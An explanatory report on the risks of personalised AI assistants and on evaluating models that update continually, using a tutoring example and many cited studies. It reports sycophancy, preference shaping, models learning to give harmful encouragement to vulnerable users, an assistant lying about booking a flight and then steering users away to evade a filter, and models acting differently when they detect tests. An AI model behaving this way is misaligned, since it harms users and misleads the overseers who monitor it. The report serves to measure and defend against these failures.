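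Filtering can remove known kinds of insecure code and false claims that someone can check. It also has to cover answers that users praise, because Liu and colleagues found users praising a model for harmful responses. Nie and colleagues filter user traffic for safety and privacy before training on it, and limit any one chatbot character to 3% of the sampled conversations. They introduced that cap to keep the data balanced, but it would also limit the damage from a single manipulated character. None of this shows how well such defences would stop a determined group, so a team should test them against simulated attackers first.

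### Whether harmless personal training weakens safety

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when nobody intends harm. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely reduced a model's safety. Content filters can't prevent this, because the examples contain nothing objectionable. The choice of examples also matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that weakened safety by picking harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal representations.

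Ben's few hundred conversations would be more than enough data for this to happen. But these studies are mostly about training models for particular tasks, so they don't show how often an adapter trained on one person's tastes would have the same effect. The risk may be smaller if the adapter mainly changes style, and greater if the user complains about every refusal, because the system would then learn only from answers that comply.

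The team can test each new adapter by giving the model a fixed set of harmful requests with and without it, and hold back any adapter that makes the model refuse fewer of them. A written profile avoids this problem because it doesn't change the weights, although text in the prompt can still affect what the model agrees to do.

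## When adapting to users means flattering or steering them

Suppose the tutoring assistant can either correct a faulty proof or praise it. Ana approves of 80% of corrections and 30% of praise, while Ben approves of 40% of corrections and 90% of praise. A tutor that always corrects averages 60% approval, as does one that always praises. A tutor that corrects Ana and praises Ben averages 85%. If months of undeserved praise then change Ana's preferences to match Ben's, the tutor can praise both students and get 90%, although neither has learned to write a better proof.

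Praising Ben's faulty proof is sycophancy, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update. Treating Ben worse than Ana because he rewards that treatment is targeting. Changing Ana's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy is preference shaping. All three raise approval because it measures only whether a user liked a response, not what the user failed to notice or would have liked before using the assistant.

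### Telling sycophancy from warranted agreement

A test that counted all agreement as sycophancy would penalise the tutor for telling Ana that a correct proof is correct. The Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment that calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

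Their grader, a language model, first labels the user's claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It then rates the response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6), and flags any response that fails to challenge a claim that needed it. A response can fail without openly agreeing with the user. In one of the study's examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the assistant replies that the science is "complex and still debated".

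To check the grader, three of the researchers labelled 299 responses, discussed their disagreements and took the majority label. The grader matched that label on 92% of responses (kappa = 0.84). All 24 errors were false alarms, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity 86%. On a separate set of 99 responses, it matched the agreed labels of five experts 93% of the time. The 14% false-alarm rate can't hold for every model, though, because the grader flagged the least sycophantic model in the study's main test only 0.18% of the time. Comparisons between conditions are therefore safer than the absolute rates.

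### Where the pressure to agree comes from

A common explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer responses that agree with them, and models learn this preference from their choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this explanation on three collections of human preferences. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena contains votes by real users, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

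| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and the two responses were equally agreeable in 40% to 70% of comparisons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. That describes HH-RLHF better than Chatbot Arena, where the largest gap they list is for invalid moral claims. They didn't train a model on these choices, so the study doesn't show how much sycophancy training on them would produce.

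The researchers trained models on the verdicts of LLM judges. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic responses. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one rubric that emphasised it and one that emphasised its opposite. The social harmony rubric rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time when trained with rubrics that emphasised the values, compared with 36.93% for the opposite rubrics and 37.89% for a neutral one.

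The gap was positive for all 20 values and grew from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500, when it was still growing. But the researchers had chosen the values to produce this effect, and 20 values picked at random gave gaps in both directions. The result is a good reason to read a judge's rubric before training on it, but it doesn't show how often ordinary rubrics cause the problem.

Personalisation had the largest effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models prompts containing a profile of an invented person, followed by a message in which that person made a doubtful claim. The 3,298 messages were each designed to elicit agreement.

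| Text before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +6.97 points |
| The user's profile, then a long personal conversation | +3.53 |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation about maths and science | +2.42 |
| A long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Someone else's profile | Little change |
| A long conversation about maths and science, no profile | −1.45 |

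All 14 models agreed inappropriately more often when given the matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. In the controls, another person's profile or a long technical conversation didn't have this effect, which suggests that the personal content caused it. The user's manner mattered even more than the profile. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% from users who invited it.

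The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use, because invented people state their preferences more plainly than real ones and the researchers built each message around the person's profile. However, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also found that models agreed with users more when they had memory profiles of them. Llama 4 Scout was an exception, perhaps because it built the profiles poorly.

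### How memory loses the correction

A memory system can make this worse by storing what the user believed and leaving out the assistant's reply. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial systems with generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception. They then asked the model a related question and measured how often it switched from a correct answer to the one the misconception suggested.

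On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole earlier conversation. With extracted memories, the rate was 41.2% for Mem0, 34.3% for MemOS and 18.1% for Zep. On science and medical questions, the rate rose from 1.1% to at most 3.7%, so the danger seems much greater when a question has no firm factual answer.

On moral questions, Mem0's results were almost the same whether or not the assistant had criticised the misconception. When the user then accepted the criticism, the rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. A tutor with this kind of memory might therefore remember that Ben thinks his proof method is valid but forget telling him it isn't, unless he had accepted the correction.

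*PersistBench* (2026) includes memories of a user's identity and claimed expertise as well as their beliefs, because a model may flatter users about who they are and defer to them as experts. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether an assistant will confirm a memory it never stored.

### Learning which users reward bad advice

A model can learn to target particular users only if it can tell users apart and its reward depends on their approval. The best-known demonstration is by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Most approved of sound advice, but a minority approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give in.

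Even when only 2% of users belonged to that minority, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and gave harmful encouragement mainly to them, while still behaving properly with everyone else. An audit of 100 random conversations would include about two of these users on average, and 13% of such audits would include none of them.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety training, even as 75% of the data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even though it improved scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Using a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the assistant from lying that it had booked a flight in a setting where the booking tool always failed. But the assistant learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

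That study is now two years old, used fairly small models and had no real users. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) adapted three of its settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, using a different reinforcement learning method. Harmful targeting appeared again, but its relation to model size depended on the setting. In therapy conversations, larger models targeted vulnerable users less (rank correlation −0.84). When a general assistant gave advice or discussed politics, larger models did it more (+0.81 and +0.72).

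Much of the difference came from the prompt. Telling the general assistant that it was a therapist removed the link between size and harm. The larger models seem to have been better both at following an explicit cue to be careful and at detecting from a user's writing style that they wanted validation. Two models without safety training behaved about as badly in the therapy setting as the smallest safety-trained ones, so size alone gave no protection.

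Half of the users in this follow-up were vulnerable, so it doesn't retest the 2% result. It does offer some hope, because simulated users in both advice settings also gave higher ratings to responses that asked them questions, so a model could earn approval without encouraging harm. But of seven existing safety benchmarks, only the sycophancy benchmark helped much in predicting which models would go wrong, and only where the model had to infer what the user wanted to hear.

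Personal adapters don't solve this problem, because an adapter trained only on Ben's approval has nothing to balance his taste for praise. Williams and colleagues expect user-specific models to make the effects worse.

### Five days with a personalised adviser

These experiments measured how models behave, not how they affect people. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot received summaries of each person's earlier sessions. For another, it received a description of each person based on a long questionnaire. For the control group, it had no personal information.

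Most of the changes happened in all three groups. With each session, people felt closer to the chatbot (d = 0.19) and found it more competent (0.15) and more useful (0.12). The measure d is the size of a change divided by the variation the statistical model leaves unexplained. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Personalisation had no clear effect on any of these ratings, on regret about sharing information, or on how many impossible suggestions people accepted from the AI in a final task.

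It did make some differences compared with the control group:

| Outcome | Memory (d) | Questionnaire (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the chatbot knew them and adapted to them | +0.67 | +0.79 |
| Taking up its advice, first session | −0.35 | −0.41 |
| Accepting plausible AI suggestions in the final task | +0.17 | No clear difference |
| Thinking it acceptable to seek advice from chatbots, after five days | −0.23 | −0.16 |
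| Comfort asking a human expert, relative to asking a chatbot, after five days | No clear difference | +0.29 |

The number of personal details people shared per conversation also rose faster in the memory group, by about 0.25 a session compared with 0.16 in the control group, although the memory group didn't report more intimate conversations. The final row shows the only significant difference between groups from the planned analyses, apart from the check that people noticed the personalisation. The researchers didn't correct the other results for the number of comparisons they made, so some may be due to chance.

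Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may at first resist advice from a chatbot that seems to know them. But on the first day, the memory group's chatbot had no information about its users and differed from the control only in having instructions on how to personalise. Those instructions could explain the lower uptake in both groups.

The trial is reassuring about sudden effects of personalisation, but it can't rule out slow ones. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't separate the effects of repeated use from those of answering the same questions every day. The researchers assigned the topics and didn't measure sycophancy. Above all, the models were never trained on participants' approval, so they couldn't learn targeting or gain from shaping preferences.

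Other experiments with real people measure manipulation more directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separates how often a model uses manipulative methods from whether it changes people's beliefs or behaviour. A team needs both measurements, because an honest argument can also change someone's mind.

### When users and models adapt to each other

Over a longer period, users may adapt to the model while it adapts to them. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) analyses this mathematically for writing style. A style here is how often a writer uses each of a set of features, such as certain words or sentence structures. Each writer has a preferred style but moves partway towards the style of the model's suggestions. The model then updates on what people write.

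Two numbers decide the outcome. λ is how strongly writers conform to the model, and ρ is how much of a model's feedback comes from its own user rather than from everybody. If λ is below 1 and the same for all writers, each writer settles at

p = ηr + (1 − η)P, where η = (1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ)

and P is the average style of the population. The differences between writers shrink to a share η of the differences between their preferred styles. Suppose λ is 0.6. With feedback only from the whole population (ρ = 0), 40% of the difference survives. With half of it from the individual, 57% survives, and with all of it from the individual, everyone ends up writing in their preferred style. In simulations with 100 writers, the researchers' measure of diversity rose from 0.057 to 0.171 as ρ went from 0 to 1.

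This supports personalisation, but it assumes that preferred styles never change, which rules out preference shaping. Suppose instead that people slowly come to prefer whatever they have been writing. Unless ρ is 1, their writing is always closer to the average than their preferences are, so those preferences would move towards the average until the differences disappeared.

The model also covers only style, and its simulations use no data from real writers. The same result would be much less welcome for beliefs, because a model that learned only from Ben and matched him perfectly would preserve his distinctive mistakes along with his distinctive style.

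### What personalisation gets right

A generic assistant isn't neutral either. It has its own style, and Thejaswi and colleagues cite several studies in which shared models made people's writing more alike. A generic assistant also keeps failing the same users, as it would Ben if it gave everyone hints.

Sometimes a model should agree with its user. If Ben's proof works, his tutor should tell him so, and inventing objections to seem independent would also fail him. Bensal and colleagues found that when the stored belief was right and the model had at first been wrong, Mem0 led the model to the right answer on 87% of moral questions and 38% of science and medical ones.

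Users disagree about validation. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined discussions of ChatGPT and found that about 9% raised serious concerns, such as support for harmful thoughts, but that some people valued the validation as a kind of therapy. An assistant can be warm to someone in distress without endorsing a false belief, and PRISM-X suggests that tuned models owe more of their appeal to more specific answers than to flattery.

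### Choosing safeguards

A service can start by limiting which personal details affect which decisions. Ben's preference for full solutions should affect how the tutor explains an error, but not whether it finds one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding profiles, or summarising them differently, when a task calls for correction. The model could check the proof without the profile, then use the profile to word the reply. Withholding everything would go too far, since an assistant that recommends recipes needs to know about a nut allergy. To decide whether to use a detail, a service can check whether it changes which answer is right or only which answer the user would welcome.

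When the assistant uses memory, it should keep both sides of the conversation. Bensal and colleagues compared three changes to Mem0 and tested whether the model could still recall facts from long conversations.

| Change | Sycophancy on moral questions | Correct recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warn the model that memories may be mistaken | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Extract memories from the assistant's messages too | 20.3% | 75.2% |
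| Replace extracted memories with a summary of both sides | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Summaries did best, but they still produced about twice as much sycophancy as the full conversation. They also had no way to reconcile old information with new, so they would probably get worse over months of use. When the system extracted the assistant's messages, it often recorded the correction as part of the user's own opinion.

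Limits on the prompt don't help if training on user approval still teaches the model to flatter. User ratings should therefore not influence what the model learns about facts and safety. Ben's ratings could train the length and layout of explanations, while a proof checker or a judge with a reference solution decides whether the tutor assessed his work correctly. This is more reliable than filtering out bad conversations afterwards, because the model isn't rewarded for errors that a filter would miss. It is harder in areas such as relationship advice, where there is often no reference answer.

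A team can test for targeting by giving the model the same request from a confident user and from one who is easily led, then comparing the advice. The requests should resemble those in the training data, because Williams and colleagues found that general benchmarks missed the behaviour.

Asking users for their considered preferences improves the feedback. In *RLHS* (2025), users act on a chatbot's advice and see a simulated outcome, such as whether a product has the features they wanted, before they rate the conversation. The tutor could similarly wait until Ben's homework comes back before asking him whether its help was good. This would expose empty praise, but feedback would come later and less often, and some harms would take longer than a week to appear.

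Even a rating Ben gives after careful thought can miss preference shaping, because by then he may judge the tutor by standards it taught him. He may also have changed his mind for good reasons. Akbulut and colleagues propose reflective endorsement as a guide for personalised systems and recommend letting people find and remove what they have shared. The tutor could ask Ben at the start of term what he wants to be able to do without help, and show him his answer whenever it asks whether he still wants full solutions.

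## Evaluating a model that keeps changing

A test before release describes only the version tested. If the tutoring service updates its shared weights every night, students use a different model each morning. If 10,000 students each have an adapter, the service can produce 10,000 new models a night, and testing each on 200 questions would produce two million answers to grade. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that teams should monitor deployed models over time, with alarms for abrupt changes in properties such as safety and refusals. The team has to decide what to measure every night, what to measure on a sample, and which results would stop an update.

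### Which test sets to keep

The service needs a fixed set of general-ability and safety questions, including requests where agreeing with the user is wrong, such as the reversed proof. Because the questions stay the same, a change in the score must come from the model, the judge or chance. The team should keep these questions out of the training data and hold a second set in reserve, because choosing updates by their scores on one set gradually fits the model to that set. If 20 updates are equally good and their scores each have a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3.7 points above the average by luck.

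The service also needs held-out requests from each student. It could train Ben's adapter on four of every five choices he makes and test whether it predicts the fifth. After 40 choices, it would have only 8 to test on, which gives a margin of error of about 35 percentage points. Eight choices are enough to detect an adapter that has gone badly wrong, but not to compare two good ones. Pooling the held-out choices of thousands of students can show whether the updating method works. The held-out choices should be recent, and some should come from the weeks before exams, when Ben wants hints.

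Neither set covers requests that nobody anticipated, so people should also label a fresh random sample of conversations every week. Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents*, describe a system at the retailer Lowe's that scores about 50,000 chatbot records a day. Four annotators checked it on 12,980 records, sampled at random within categories, without knowing which model had produced the scores. Only one person labelled each record, so the check can't measure how well the annotators agree. The system stores the model version, prompt template and configuration with every score, which a team needs to work out later why a score changed.

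Models can often tell that they are being tested, which makes test scores a less reliable guide to ordinary use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which 43% of transcripts showed signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. The effect on scores is hard to predict. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions. A team should therefore build some of its tests from real requests and check whether the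 results match what it sees in use. Monitoring models in use may also become harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) finds that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

### Why the training score must not decide release

Training a model on a score nearly always raises that score, so the rise is weak evidence that the update is good. If the model has exploited a flaw in the score, a release test that uses the same score will miss the damage. The release decision should rest on something the training did not use, such as a proof checker, human labels or a judge with a different rubric. Even then, if a team keeps adjusting the training until an update passes, the test becomes part of the training and is no longer independent.

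The judge can also change while the assistant stays the same. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the current judge repeatedly rescore a set of "anchors", which are old answers with human labels. The answers and labels never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels must come from the judge.

Li tested this method on simulated streams of 1,200 scored answers, in which Gemini 3.5 Flash silently replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge after the first 300. With 200 anchors and one rescored for every five new answers, the method detected the change in all 60 runs, typically about 500 answers later. With 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 new answers, it detected the change in only 4 runs. On a second dataset, the setup with 200 anchors detected the change in 50 of 60 runs.

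A stricter judge is more dangerous, because it makes the assistant appear to be getting worse when it isn't. Li's rule attributes the apparent decline to the judge if the anchors raise an alarm before the main monitor does or within a set number of answers afterwards. With a window of 300 answers, the rule correctly identified a stricter prompt as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. However, the team has to wait for the window to pass before it can conclude that the assistant itself has declined.

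Anchors can't reveal every problem. If the tutor starts writing a new kind of answer that the judge misreads, scores on the old answers will look normal. The team should therefore collect new labels and recalibrate when:

- the judge's model, prompt or settings change;
- its scores on the anchors shift;
- the assistant's answers change noticeably, since Fiedler found that a judge's error rates can differ between models;
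- the mix of requests changes, which Divekar warns can degrade a correction based on older labels.

### How to check every night without constant false alarms

Suppose the team tests every night whether the tutor has become worse, using new data each time and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If nothing ever changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 nights is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79.

Over a year, the team should expect about 18 false alarms. If the nightly tests share data, they aren't independent and the figure will differ, but false alarms will still accumulate. Li ran a common kind of monitor, which repeats a standard test on the latest scores whenever a new score arrives. It raised an alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed.

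One remedy is to divide the 5% among the 30 tests. Each night's test then has a false-alarm rate of 0.17%, and the score has to fall by about 2.9 standard errors to trigger an alarm, compared with 1.6 before. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) shows that such corrections make real declines much harder to detect. The team also has to decide in advance how many tests it will run.

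A sequential test lets the team check the results as often as it likes. Many of these tests use e-values. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) defines an e-value as a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if nothing is wrong. The team starts with a total of 1 and multiplies it by a new e-value as each piece of evidence arrives. If nothing is wrong, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the team checks.

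For example, a teacher compares answers from last month's and tonight's versions of the tutor without knowing which is which. Each preference for the old answer multiplies the total by 1.4, and each preference for the new one multiplies it by 0.6. The average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1 if the two versions are equally good, and below 1 if the new one is better.

| Comparisons so far | 5 | 10 | 15 | 19 |
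|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher prefers the old version | 4 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 2.3 | 5.3 | 12.2 | 20.2 |

After 19 comparisons the total passes 20, and the team can stop and reject the update. An ordinary test on the same 19 comparisons would give a p-value of about 0.01, so being able to stop at any time makes the test somewhat less sensitive.

The multipliers act like the size of a bet. If the teacher prefers the old version 70% of the time, multipliers of 1.4 and 0.6 bring the total to 20 after about 36 comparisons on average. If the teacher prefers it only 60% of the time, the same multipliers tend to shrink the total slightly, and it may never reach 20. Multipliers closer to 1, such as 1.2 and 0.8, are a smaller bet and would reach 20 after about 150 comparisons. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, average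 over many bet sizes so that they don't have to guess the right one.

SOLD is a method for deciding whether an update has improved a model's accuracy, worsened it or left it within a set tolerance. It uses a judge to choose which answers people should label. If both versions give the same final answer to a question, SOLD counts that question as unchanged, and no label is needed. In simulations with 3,000 questions, it needed 23 to 159 labels per decision when the versions gave different final answers to 15% of the questions, and 128 to 1,535 when all the answers differed, as they usually do in free text. A service can therefore need fewer labels if it compares final answers where possible. Picking questions at random with the same judge took 1.16 times as many labels as SOLD.

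A sequential test can be slow to detect a decline that follows a long good period. Suppose the new tutor wins 30 of its first 40 comparisons, which lowers the total to about 0.000006. If the tutor then loses 70% of comparisons, the test needs about 180 more to raise an alarm, instead of 36 from a fresh start. The team can start a new test every month, but each one has its own 5% risk of a false alarm unless the team raises the threshold.

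The guarantee also depends on assumptions that real data can break. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) studied real forecasting systems, where detectors designed to limit the rate of false alarms went off in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. Most of the damage came from the system's automatic response to its alarms. The study recommends counting alarms on data known to be clean before relying on a detector. Pausing updates after an alarm and having a person decide what happens next would also be sensible, since a pause does little harm if the alarm is false.

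### Finding the students a model serves badly

If an update raises satisfaction by 3 points for 95% of students and lowers it by 40 points for the other 5%, the average rises by 0.85 points and the update looks like a small success. In one of Li's experiments, quality fell in only one topic, and a monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop, even when a strong judge scored 30% of the answers. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected it with the same number of judgements.

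With 10,000 adapters, the service could run about 20 automatic safety checks on every adapter that changed and give the full set of tests to a random sample. If it tests 300 random adapters and finds no serious failure, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% have one. It should also test extra adapters from higher-risk groups, such as those that moved furthest from the original model, those with very little data and those whose students have complained. When it calculates overall figures, it has to weight these groups by their real share of students.

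Next to the average, the team should report:

- the share of students whose score is below a minimum set in advance;
- the score at the 10th percentile, and the average score of the students below it;
- the share who would be better off with the generic model or with last month's version;
- the number of adapters that fail any serious safety question, with no averaging.

The lowest scores are partly due to bad luck. Suppose each of the 10,000 students is satisfied with 80% of answers and rates ten. About 330 of them will be satisfied with five or fewer by chance. If a team gave those students a new model, their scores would rise even if the new model were no better. The team should use half of each student's ratings to find badly served students and the other half to measure how badly they are served.

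### Estimating a new version's value from old logs

Before trying a new policy on students, a team can sometimes estimate its effect from records of the old one. This is called off-policy evaluation. If the old system chose among its options at random and recorded the probabilities, the simplest estimate of the new policy's value is

V = (1/n) × Σ wᵢrᵢ, where wᵢ = π_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ | xᵢ).

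Here rᵢ is the student's reaction to aᵢ, the answer to request xᵢ, and the weight wᵢ shows how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to give that answer.

Suppose the old tutor gave hints 90% of the time and full solutions 10% of the time. In 1,000 records, students approved 540 of 900 hints and 80 of 100 solutions. The new policy would reverse the proportions, so each hint has a weight of 1/9 and each solution a weight of 9. The estimate is (540/9 + 80 × 9)/1,000 = 0.78, which is the approval rate expected from a mix of 10% hints and 90% solutions. But its standard error is about 0.077, because nearly all the information comes from the 100 solutions. Testing the new policy directly on about 30 requests would give an equally precise estimate. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records would roughly halve the error in this example, but introduce a slight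 bias.

Off-policy evaluation fails if the old tutor never gave an answer that the new one would give, because the logs contain no reactions to it. It also works badly for a new version of the model. If the new version makes each of the 100 tokens in an answer 5% more likely than the old version did, that answer gets a weight of 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, and a few such answers can decide the result. The method is therefore more useful for choosing among a few styles than for comparing two versions of a model.

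Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem when choosing answers for people to label. A standard design called Neyman allocation rarely picks answers the judge is confident about, and gives them a large weight when it does. A sequential test then has to bet cautiously in case one of those labels contradicts the judge. In the hardest simulated case, this design needed 1,426 labels when the judge was 93.3% accurate and 2,743 when it was 99.9% accurate.

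The team also can't measure slow effects from logs of immediate reactions. If hints frustrate Ben today but help him in the exam, a score based on his immediate reaction will be too low, however carefully the team weights the logged data.

### What MemoryBench finds about learning from feedback

Most tests of memory check whether a system can find a fact in a long conversation. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025; published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026) tests whether a system does later tasks better after feedback on earlier ones. It combines 11 datasets of everyday, legal and academic tasks in two languages. Each system received feedback on four fifths of the cases and was scored on the rest. A language model played the users, criticising answers in words and, in some experiments, clicking buttons such as "like" or "copy".

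The researchers compared three memory systems, A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS, with plain retrieval, which stores past conversations and searches them for relevant text. All used Qwen3-8B in the main experiments. Systems with some form of memory mostly beat the same model without it, but none of the three consistently beat plain retrieval. On tasks with short requests and long answers, the model with no memory did best.

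Ai and colleagues suggest that the memory systems treat feedback as more facts to store, when it is information about how to do a task. The memory systems did beat keyword retrieval on Locomo, a test of recall from long conversations that earlier studies had used to develop them. A team that chose a memory system by its Locomo score could therefore be disappointed by how well the system learns from complaints. Speed is a problem too, since MemoryOS usually took more than 17 seconds to process each case.

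Scores also fluctuated considerably as feedback accumulated, especially on legal and academic tasks. A single measurement at the end could be unusually high or low, so a team should plot results over the whole period.

Feedback from real users would probably be harder to learn from, because the simulated users had access to reference answers or grading criteria and could recognise mistakes that a student would miss. Annotators found it hard to tell the simulated comments from human ones, but that shows only that the comments sounded realistic. The benchmark also measures how well a system does tasks, which gives little evidence of whether it suits a particular person.

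### Releasing an update and taking it back

For an update to shared weights, the team could proceed as follows:

1. **Save the current state.** This includes the weights, adapters, profiles, prompts and settings, and the version of the judge.
2. **Run the fixed tests.** Reject the update if it fails a safety limit or loses more general ability than the team has agreed to accept.
3. **Do a shadow run.** The new version answers copies of real requests, but students see only the old version's answers. Teachers compare a sample without knowing which is which. This can reveal errors, delays and strange answers, but not how students react.
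4. **Release to a small random group of students.** Each student should keep the same version throughout. If an update seriously harms 1% of students, a group of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them, and a group of 500 less than a 1% chance.
5. **Apply a stop rule written in advance.** For example, stop if a sequential test for lower quality reaches 20, or if a single confirmed answer breaks a serious safety rule.
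6. **Widen the release in stages,** and keep a few students on the old version for longer to detect slow effects.
7. **Roll back if the rule says so.** Restore the whole saved state and set aside the data collected since.

The last step matters because restoring the old weights may not be enough to undo the damage. If the examples that caused the problem stay in the training data, the next update will reintroduce it. Adapters and profiles may also have changed to fit the faulty version.

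Careful tests before release can predict what happens afterwards. At Amazon, Divekar's method ranked three versions of a search system by using 100 human labels to correct 8,400 verdicts from a language model. Without the correction, the verdicts could not separate the versions. An A/B test confirmed the order, and the winning version raised daily sales by about 4%.

These stages take days, so the service can't complete them if the shared weights change every night. It could release those changes weekly and update only the adapters each night. Ben's new adapter has only one user, so the team can't try it on a small group of students. The team can instead test the updating method on a random group, run automatic checks on each new adapter and let Ben return to an earlier one himself.

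When the measurements disagree, the pattern often suggests where to look first.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rises while factual accuracy falls | Training rewards flattery or confident mistakes | Requests with known answers where the user is wrong |
| The training score rises but human labels don't improve | The model is exploiting the score | Length, style and the highest-scoring answers |
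| The judge's scores fall on both new answers and anchors | The judge has changed | The judge's version and prompt |
| Recent topics improve while others get worse | Forgetting | The mix of topics in recent training data |
| The average is steady but complaints rise | Harm to a small group | Results by topic, language and length of use |
| Satisfaction rises while fewer students return | Dissatisfied students have left | A survey that includes students who stopped |
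| An adapter refuses fewer harmful requests | Personal training has weakened safety | The same requests without the adapter |
| Test scores hold while real conversations get worse | Leaked, recognised or unrepresentative test questions | New questions taken from recent use |
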